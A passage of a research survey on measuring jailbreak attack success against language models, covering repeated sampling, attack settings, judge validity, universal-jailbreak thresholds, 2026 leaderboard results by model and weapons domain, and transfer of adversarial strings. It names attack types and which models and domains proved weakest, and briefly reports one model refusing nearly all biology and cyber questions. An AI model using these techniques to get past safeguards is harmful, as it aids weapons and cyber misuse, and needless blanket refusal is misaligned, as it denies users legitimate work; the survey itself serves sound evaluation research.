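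Repetition can make a model look much less safe even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, which answered none of them on a single try. They then sampled 100 answers to each request at an ordinary randomness setting. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 50% when judged with the StrongREJECT instructions. It was 100% with the refusal-phrase judge, partly because that judge accepted incoherent answers. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the real figure at about 42%.

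Testing every request a thousand times takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict the result from fewer tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious method of estimating *p* for each request from 100 tries, putting it into the formula, and averaging across requests. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the prediction for 1,000 tries was off by 12 percentage points on average, and every error was an underestimate.

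The method errs because 100 tries are too few to detect small probabilities. A request with a *p* of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries, and the method then predicts that the request will never succeed. Yet 1,000 tries would produce at least one success 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that *p* varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitting that distribution reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

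The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request did worse on the first try than one using a model trained to write jailbreaks, but it was ahead by the 15th try.

### How success grows with more samples

Researchers at Harvard studied the shape of this growth. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, looked at the share of requests that remain unanswered after *k* samples. When they sent harmful requests plainly, this share fell roughly as a power of *k*:

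1 − ASR ≈ *C* × *k*^(−*ν*)

Here *C* and *ν* are constants that depend on the model and the requests. If *ν* is 0.5, for example, an attacker needs 100 times as many samples to cut the unanswered share to a tenth. When the researchers added text from an automated search attack, some models gave way much faster:

1 − ASR ≈ *C* × *k*^(−*ν*) × *e*^(−*μk*)

The new factor makes the unanswered share shrink exponentially. They attribute this to the safest requests in the set. Without a strong attack, a few requests are almost certain to be refused every time, which keeps the ASR down even after many samples. A strong attack gives every request at least some minimum chance of success, represented by *μ*, so repeated sampling soon gets an answer to each one. In the worked example above, the set in which every request has a *p* of 2% behaves as if under a strong attack, while the set in which half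 the requests are invulnerable can never exceed an ASR of 50%.

The faster growth appeared in Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. A stronger GPT model still showed the slower growth under attack, so the exponential law may describe weak models better than the ones most people use.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both formulas. In tests on small open models with up to 10,000 tries per request, the exponent *ν* kept drifting as the number of tries grew, so the curve was not a true power law. Biroli also argues that the switch to exponential growth could come from using a finite list of requests. Any such list has a hardest request, and after enough tries only that one has yet to succeed. The chance that every try at it has failed then falls exponentially, even though a longer list might have included harder requests. This alternative explanation does not prove the Harvard account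 wrong. Most of Biroli's experiments also added noise inside the model, which users of a hosted service cannot do.

All three accounts imply that the ASR after many tries depends on how vulnerability varies between requests, so the average alone is not enough to predict it. Because they give different curves, predictions far beyond the number of tries tested are uncertain.

### The attack's settings

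Most attacks have several settings, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this hides by running two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests and scoring the results with HarmBench's own classifier. The first attack teaches the model an encoding and then sends the request in that encoding. They ran it with 36 combinations of settings on each of three open models. The second uses another language model to rewrite the request, and they ran it with nine combinations on two models.

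| Attack and target | Best setting | Average setting | Requests answered under at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |

A researcher could truthfully report the encoding attack's success rate on Mistral as 16%, 81% or 100%. The average, 16%, is relevant to an attacker who picks settings blindly, and the 100% in the last column is relevant to one who tries them all. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three figures. The last column also partly reflects repetition, because 36 settings give the attacker 36 chances at each request. Repeating the best setting 36 times might have produced some of the same increase, and would be a useful comparison.

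Changing the number and arrangement of tries can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared a rewriting attack with a fiction attack on Vicuna 7B. The rewriting attack initially had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, but it was allowed up to 25 answers per request while the fiction attack was allowed one. When each attack was allowed up to five, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

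*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over a conversation, similarly found that limiting the attacks' budget made some much less successful, particularly those that restart or backtrack after a refusal, but hardly affected others.

### The safeguards left on

Most of these experiments attacked small open models with no safeguards outside the model, so their success rates measure trained refusal alone. Timm and colleagues attacked hosted models through the companies' services, with any other safeguards the companies used still in place. The researchers mostly used high reasoning settings, which generally make a model harder to jailbreak.

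In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted two of the classifier systems they tested to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of ordinary chats. A stricter setting would have lowered the ASR but produced more false positives, so researchers need to report the ASR and the false-positive rate together.

### Measuring attacks by compute

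Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes, and a single step of an automated search can take far more than sending a ready-made prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they use. A model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses about 4 trillion operations for a 250-token answer. The researchers plotted success against total computation and read off how much an attack needed to succeed on half of the requests.

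One study tested ten open models with three attacks, allowing up to ten queries per request and repeating each test with ten random seeds. All three attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% against one base model with no safety training. But to get halfway to that rate, a search using the model's parameters needed 59 trillion operations per request, while rewriting by another model needed 11 trillion and ready-made templates needed 9 trillion. An attacker would therefore have little reason to choose the search, but ASR alone does not show this.

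Computation is a less natural measure for comparing models of different sizes. The search attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach the halfway point on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter version. But the larger model uses about 14 times as much computation per token, so much of the difference would exist even if the two were equally easy to jailbreak.

*Fair ASR* (2026) also objects that outsiders usually cannot know how much computation a closed model uses, and that a single total combines resources that face different limits. For example, a provider can cap queries to its own model but not what attackers run on their own computers. *Fair ASR* prefers to give every attack the same number of calls to the target. This seems better for hosted services, while total computation is more useful for open-weight models that attackers run themselves.

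### When a jailbroken answer is worthless

A model may comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. HarmBench's judge counts an apparent attempt to comply as a success even if the content is wrong, as did the people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. This makes sense for testing whether a safeguard failed, but it is a poor measure of how much the answer would help a criminal.

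Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a judge that checks whether the instructions in a model's answer would work. It splits the answer into steps, checks each one by web search, identifies which steps depend on others, and checks that their order is possible. They applied it to samples of multi-step answers that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 22% of the sample from one dataset, 35% from another, 51% from JailbreakBench and none from the fourth. The samples were small (49 to 77 answers each), and a rejection shows only that the new judge disagreed with the old label.

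Wu and colleagues also tested judges on 154 answers that models had written to sound harmful while deliberately including errors. Five existing methods accepted between 57% and 96% of them, with StrongREJECT's rule accepting the most. Their new judge still accepted 42%, so it spots false successes better but is far from reliable. Nobody had separately confirmed that every answer was wrong. They say that their method should supplement tests of refusal, because a model should not attempt an answer at all on topics such as biological weapons.

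A jailbreak can also make a model less capable. Checking answers to harmful questions takes rare expertise, so researchers measure this loss by applying the jailbreak to difficult harmless questions. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer, accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

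More capable models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. Weaker models lose more partly because they often fail to decode disguised questions. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% under one automated attack that gets past classifiers while leaving the question unchanged.

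Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making powerful models less useful. But they used only multiple-choice questions, and performance generally fell more on those that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. Loss of capability may still hinder an attacker on long projects, but there is much less evidence for this.

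### What counts as universal

Teams that look for universal jailbreaks also have to decide how many requests a jailbreak must get answered. They have used several thresholds:

| Rule | Requests | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general definition | Harmful requests in one domain | More than half |
| Anthropic's bug-bounty test, reported in February 2025 | 10 | All 10 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, "high-risk" | 8 | More than 5 |
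| Cunningham and colleagues, strictest level | 8 | All 8 |
| Timm and colleagues | 72 in each of five domains | More than 75% in at least one domain |

The threshold for success can change the result even when the attacks are the same. Against an older version of Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 high-risk jailbreaks, but only four of them got answers to all eight questions. For both counts, an answer had to contain at least half as much of the relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

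More than five out of eight means at least six, or 75%, which is close to FAR.AI's threshold. But luck matters more with eight requests than with 72. If a jailbreak works 60% of the time, independently for each request, it has about a 32% chance of succeeding on at least six out of eight, but a below 1% chance of passing 75% on 72 requests.

Judge error also affects these counts. FAR.AI's judge misses 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed them at random, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The real effect should be smaller, because clear, detailed answers are probably easier to recognise than borderline ones. Even so, a study could report no universal jailbreaks in a domain because its judge missed some successes.

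## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Results for models released in 2026 range from no reliable attack to attacks that get nearly every harmful request answered. Comparing the models under the same attacks is more useful than averaging the results, because an average would hide how much the models differ.

### Four flagship models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, offers the fullest public comparison. Timm and colleagues attacked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' own services. The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

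The team built its attacks from 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the techniques because companies tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The techniques allow over 100 million combinations, so a program assembled 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer chose another 500, favouring techniques that usually work. All 1,500 were static attacks, fixed before the test began.

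Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where fewer than four were answered. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per domain, and ran those that got at least half of these answered on the full 72. They counted an attack as universal if it then passed FAR.AI's 75% threshold in at least one domain.

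| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 95% interval for that rate | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0–8.0% | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1–2.8% | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0–0.38% | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0–0.38% | 0 | None found |

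Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, and on Gemini 46% were, compared with 1.8%. Yet both methods tended to succeed most often on the same combinations of model and domain. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more reliably, without finding many new ones.

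Without an attack, all four models refused almost every request. The researchers sent each model the 360 requests in plain words, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies complied. Grok answered 15, Gemini and Sol one each, and Fable none.

The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Newer models are not always safer, however. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

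### Why none in 1,000 does not mean none

A search that finds nothing puts a limit on how common working attacks can be. Timm and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a sample. When none of *n* tries succeeds, the upper end of the interval is

*z*² ÷ (*n* + *z*²),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 1,000 tries this is 3.84 ÷ 1,003.84, or about 0.38%.

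So as many as one in 260 random attacks could still be universal on Fable 5 or Sol. At that rate, 100 million combinations would include about 380,000 universal jailbreaks, but this is an upper limit and the true number could be zero. The 500 expert-guided attacks give a looser upper limit of 0.76%, but their failure is arguably better evidence of robustness, because such attacks worked so often on the other two models.

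Neither ceiling applies to attacks built in other ways, such as those that use a technique outside FAR.AI's collection or adjust to the model's replies.

### The $14,000 minimum

FAR.AI calculated its dollar figures in two ways. For Grok ($58) and Gemini ($278), it divided the amount it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found none for Fable 5 and Sol, so it calculated a minimum cost for those models instead.

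They imagined an attacker who tests random combinations one by one until one of them proves universal. The expected cost is roughly

price per request × requests per attack × attacks tested per success.

The full formula also gives a higher estimate of the attacker's effort when the successful attacks are near-copies of each other, since the attacker then has fewer distinct ideas to come across.

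To estimate the last term, suppose that a pool of 1,000 random attacks contains *m* universal jailbreaks on average. The chance of finding none is about *e*^(−*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 3. The researchers found none, so they could be 95% confident that *m* was at most 3, which means testing at least 333 attacks per success on average. They allowed 103 requests to confirm each attack, which is usually enough to distinguish one that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Multiplying 333 by 103 gives about 34,000 requests per success, so the published minimum of $14,200 implies about 41 cents per request.

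This minimum looks too high for an attacker who screens attacks first. In FAR.AI's main scenario, the attacker tests each attack on eight requests and runs the full 103 only for those that pass. Screening cut the median cost for Gemini from $3,300 to $393, yet the minimum for Fable 5 and Sol is $14,200 with or without it. If nearly every attack failed the screen, as seems likely on these well-defended models, the attacker would use about eight requests on each, and the same formula would give a minimum of about $1,100.

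The models would still rank in the same order, but the evidence for the headline claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a cost difference of "over a hundredfold", would be much weaker. That claim also compares a simple average for Grok with a calculated minimum for the strongest models. When the researchers calculate Grok's minimum the same way, they get a cost between $102 and $206 in the four domains where random search found universal jailbreaks.

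Even Grok's weakest domain differs between the two calculations. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for cyberattacks, the lowest figure for any domain. In the second calculation, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains, at $206, and chemical weapons are the cheapest. The second calculation gives less weight to variations on the same idea, and many of the cyber jailbreaks are probably such variations. Both calculations assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

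### How much the two zeros depend on the test

The most important limit is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks. Their reason was that each one requires its own search against the live model, which would be too expensive to repeat across so many attacks and requests. They acknowledge that static attacks tend to stop making progress on the most robust models, where adaptive ones can be particularly effective. FAR.AI also withheld some of its attacks.

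Judge error is a smaller problem for the main result. The judge misses many real jailbreaks, but FAR.AI's check against human labels included 200 randomly chosen answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the labellers found no real jailbreaks in those answers after a second, blind reading of the disputed cases. The judge is therefore unlikely to have missed many successful attacks on the newer models from the same companies. The errors matter more in biology, where the judge misses the most and random search found no universal jailbreaks on any of the four models.

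FAR.AI's staff had also red-teamed the best-performing safeguards before, including Anthropic's classifiers, and Timm and colleagues draw on that experience when they describe the current versions as much more robust than earlier ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI had shown them, their models would have an advantage against attacks from the same team. That would be a real improvement in security, but it might not extend to attacks by other people.

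FAR.AI turned its collection of techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose a level that developers can reach with publicly described defences that other companies already use, so a model that fails has weaker safeguards than it needs to have. A better attack may still succeed against a model that passes.

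### What experts can do with more time

The UK government's AI Security Institute gives its red-teamers time to develop attacks against a particular system. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

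Jailbreaking had become much harder on some systems, though. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. On the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, which got 98% of the requests answered. On the later one, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack, which got 89% answered. The often-quoted 40-fold increase in effort comes from this comparison.

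The forty-fold difference is between just two models, which the Institute did not name, in the domain that companies defend most heavily, so it does not establish a trend. Hours of expert time are still a useful measure because they include the time spent inventing an attack, which FAR.AI's calculation leaves out. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

Whether testers find a universal jailbreak can depend heavily on the type of test. FAR.AI's 1,500 static attacks included none for GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a test in which the Institute's experts found one. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, even when the model was carrying out tasks over several turns. OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between the two tests. Even so, the result is a good reason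 not to treat the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol as proof that no universal jailbreak existed.

### One message or a whole conversation

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits when customers think models need extra protection. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15 models, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers.

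Single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2% to 65%, and multi-turn rates from 8% to 88%. A selection shows how differently the models behaved:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

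Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally robust in the single-turn test, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 in the conversation test. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests.

The results for Amazon's models suggest that those gaps are not purely the effect of a longer conversation. All three Nova models resisted attacks much better in the multi-turn test. A multi-turn attacker can start with any prompt that works in a single turn, so a good one should succeed at least as often on the same requests. The two tests probably differed in their requests or in the quality of their attacks. Each model also faced only about 470 multi-turn attacks, too few to distinguish most of the Claude models, whose attack success rates were between 11% and 16%.

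The two Grok results make a better-controlled comparison because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn success rate and lowered the single-turn rate by about ten points, but the model still failed more than four times in ten.

Conley and Chang's rates do not measure the chance of getting help with a weapon. The researchers deliberately included prompts that had worked well before, and their test set covered milder material such as profanity and specialised advice. They also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add.

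### The newest models

System cards and independent tests from the second half of 2026 mostly describe stronger safeguards at the leading companies. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did not refuse the other 41%, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for it in July.

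The two results are compatible because OpenAI's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that were active in FAR.AI's, and the prompts were different too. For the static tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI used prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its earlier models. Those models were therefore bound to score badly, which accounts for part of Astra's lead. To check whether Astra had also improved against unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each static test from an attacker it had not used in training.

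OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjust over several turns. If an attacker is allowed *n* attempts, the model gets credit only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. This is much closer to a real defender's position than an average over single attempts. OpenAI says that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, and that these attackers were quite different from those in its training.

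Anthropic's statements about its newer models are more mixed. The company says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. Critical is the worst grade on a jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic was developing with partner organisations and published as an early draft in July. Less severe jailbreaks may still exist, and the claim rests on the company's own testing. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

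In an outside study of the same model family, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (2026) tried four types of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks and blocked almost all of those that simply disguised the request. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which repeatedly adjust to the model's replies and which FAR.AI left out. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and scored attacks more strictly, requiring at least four of five judge models to agree that an attack had worked, instead of two of three.

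Not every new model is as well defended. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported in November that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under attack. On direct requests alone, it would have tied with the best models in FAR.AI's July test.

### Why some developers do better

General capability explains little of the difference. When the AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their robustness in a public attack competition, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The Institute's staff attribute most of the rest to how much effort and money companies put into building and testing defences, and to which products they choose to protect. In one comparison of two recent models from different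 providers, an expert needed about 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and roughly ten times as long for the other.

Timm and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the July results. Anthropic introduced layered defences against weapons misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its own with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, so both had spent at least a year improving them. The comparison cannot show which layer made the difference, but it fits an explanation based on investment in defences better than one based on the models' capability.

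F5, another company that sells security products, ran its own tests and got a similar ranking. In August 2026, F5 placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. This agreement makes it less likely that FAR.AI's ranking is due only to the particular attacks it used.

Some of Fable 5's robustness comes from blocking many requests. In FAR.AI's tests, Anthropic's service blocked every plain harmful request before the model began to answer. That was the right result, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In a general test of useful work, Artificial Analysis, which also compares models, found that Anthropic's service redirected about 8% of the tasks to the older Opus 4.8, mostly because they were science questions. FAR.AI did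 not measure false positives, so its leaderboard does not penalise developers for blocking legitimate work.

### Why some domains are safer

Companies defend biology more heavily than other domains, and the July results reflect this. The next table shows the expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak on the two weaker models, using FAR.AI's second calculation. It also shows the share of plain harmful requests that each service blocked before the model answered, averaged over the two halves of the test set.

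| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | None found | 82% | None found | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Biology is the only domain where both services blocked most requests at this stage and where random search found no universal jailbreak. The most likely explanation is that both companies run a classifier for biology and little or nothing comparable elsewhere. Blocking some plain requests does not make a domain hard to attack. Grok's service blocked 39% of plain requests about chemical weapons, but that was still its easiest domain to attack by this measure.

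With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's service blocked about 90% of biology requests and 88% of cyber requests before the model answered, but only 1% of chemical requests and 8% of those about explosives. Even so, no universal jailbreak was found in any of these domains, so trained refusals or checks on the model's output must have stopped the attacks that this first layer of blocking let through.

The AI Security Institute found an even sharper contrast within one model, where its experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes to find one for other kinds of misuse. This may be partly because some dangerous biology has few innocent uses, so a company can block requests about it without annoying many customers. Cybersecurity requests are harder to block because defenders often ask the same questions as attackers.

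### Why open weights are harder to protect

The Institute's experts took about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. Users can run an open-weight model without classifiers and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers succeeded on 98–100% of requests in every domain with the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

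Open-weight models can still be good at refusing. On F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra scored 94.65 for security and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 93.18, both slightly above OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Mini at 92.37. These scores describe the models as released, so they are relevant to a business that wants a well-behaved assistant, but much less so to someone willing to alter the model.

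Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) takes this difference into account. Its Safety Index tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any protections those services include, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which counts for more, with the share of similar harmless requests it answers. A developer therefore cannot get a top score by blocking everything, as it could on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

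## Do jailbreaks transfer between models?

People use "transfer" for three different things. In text transfer, the exact wording that jailbreaks one model also jailbreaks another. In technique transfer, the wording has to change but the same trick still works. In version transfer, a jailbreak keeps working after the developer replaces a model with a newer version.

Text jailbreaks that transfer would worry providers of closed models most, because an attacker could develop them on a downloaded model, where nobody counts queries or bans accounts.

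### Text transfer from open models to closed ones

The best-known evidence that text jailbreaks transfer between models comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search against the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco to find strings of mostly nonsensical text that made those models comply with harmful requests. They then tried the same strings on five closed models, with 388 harmful requests.

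| Target (2023) | No attack | One string | Any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column has the figures people usually quote, but it counts a request as answered if any of the strings worked. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9% and 53.6%.) PaLM 2 also had eight chances to answer each prompt. The scoring relied on matching stock phrases, which can badly overcount successes. Even so, these closed models had refused nearly everything when asked plainly, so the strings clearly affected four of the five, with Claude 2 already an exception.

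Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They used the same search method but judged the responses with a trained classifier, and measured how much each string raised the attack success rate compared with plain requests. Strings from Vicuna and Guanaco had some effect on a few models. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. They reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

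Strings did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This is limited evidence against transfer, because the search often failed to find strings that worked on the model it was attacking. On Llama 2 13B, strings made for that model raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average. When the researchers searched against both sizes at once, two of the three resulting strings got no harmful answers from either. Meade and colleagues do not deny that transferable strings exist. They claim only that this method does not find them reliably.

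### Measuring transfer against success on the source

Xu and colleagues tested text transfer for all 13 of their attacks. They wrote prompts against four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and sent them to three others (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). If an attack has a success rate of *α* on the source, and its prompts have a success rate of *η* on the target, the transfer ratio is

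*γ* = *η* ÷ *α*.

A ratio of 1 means that the prompts work as well on the target as on the source. Here are seven of the attacks, with averages over the models:

| Attack | Success on target | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| Request hidden in an ordinary task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| Gradual escalation | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| Rewriting by another model | 28.4% | 1.34 |
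| Request split into parts | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| Encoding | 3.7% | 0.14 |

Even the best attack failed more often than it succeeded on a new model. Encoding attacks did worst, possibly because small target models could not read the encoded text.

Three attacks had average ratios above 1, the two in the table and another that disguises the text. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source is better defended than the target. A prompt written against a strong model may fail on that model but still work on a weaker one. The ratio includes these cases because *η* counts every prompt the attack produced, including those that failed on the source.

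But an average ratio can also exceed 1 because of a single very low source rate. Take the attack that splits up a request. In the survey's main comparison, it succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49.5% on DeepSeek-V3. If prompts from both sources succeeded on 11.4% of requests on the target, the ratios would be

11.4 ÷ 2.5 = 4.6 for Claude, and 11.4 ÷ 49.5 = 0.23 for DeepSeek.

Their average is 2.4, even though the DeepSeek prompts lost more than three quarters of their success. Dividing the attack's average success on the targets by its average on all four sources in the main comparison gives only 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.73 for rewriting and 0.52 for the disguise attack. So some prompts probably did better on the target than on the source, but none of the three attacks seems to have done so overall.

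An attacker who wants to test prompts privately on a weak model before using them on a strong one needs those prompts to transfer, and the survey provides almost no evidence that they do. All its targets were open models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. Its results better fit the opposite concern, that someone with access to a strong model could use it to produce prompts for attacking weaker ones.

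### The same technique in new words

Technique transfer means that an attacker who starts again on each model, using the same method, succeeds on most of them. Xu and colleagues measure this with an index that economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If *αᵢ* is an attack's success rate on model *i*, that model's share of the attack's total success is *sᵢ* = *αᵢ* ÷ Σ*αⱼ*, and the index is the sum of the squared shares, Σ*sᵢ*². With ten models, the index is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one.

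Gradual escalation scored 0.11, close to the minimum, with success rates between 25% and 80% on every model. The automated search scored 0.16. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and 5% or less on the other four. Yet its finished prompts had the best text transfer in the survey, so a method can produce prompts that transfer well and still almost always fail against some models.

FAR.AI built its leaderboard on the assumption that jailbreak techniques transfer. Timm and colleagues reworded known jailbreaks because they expected the mechanisms to carry over even where providers had blocked the original text. They did not set out to test this assumption by comparing the old wording with the new.

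Their results show that techniques differ in how widely they work. For each technique, they compared the success rates of attacks with and without it. They highlight three techniques that consistently raised success across the weaker models and the domains, and three others that helped only in some cases. Whole attacks varied too. Most of the universal jailbreaks from random search worked in a single domain, while the expert's attacks more often worked in three or more.

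The leaderboard also tests whether the same text works on different models, because every model received the same 1,500 attacks. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks must have been universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. Identical prompts can evidently work on models from different companies, but success on these two did not predict success on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

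### From one version to the next

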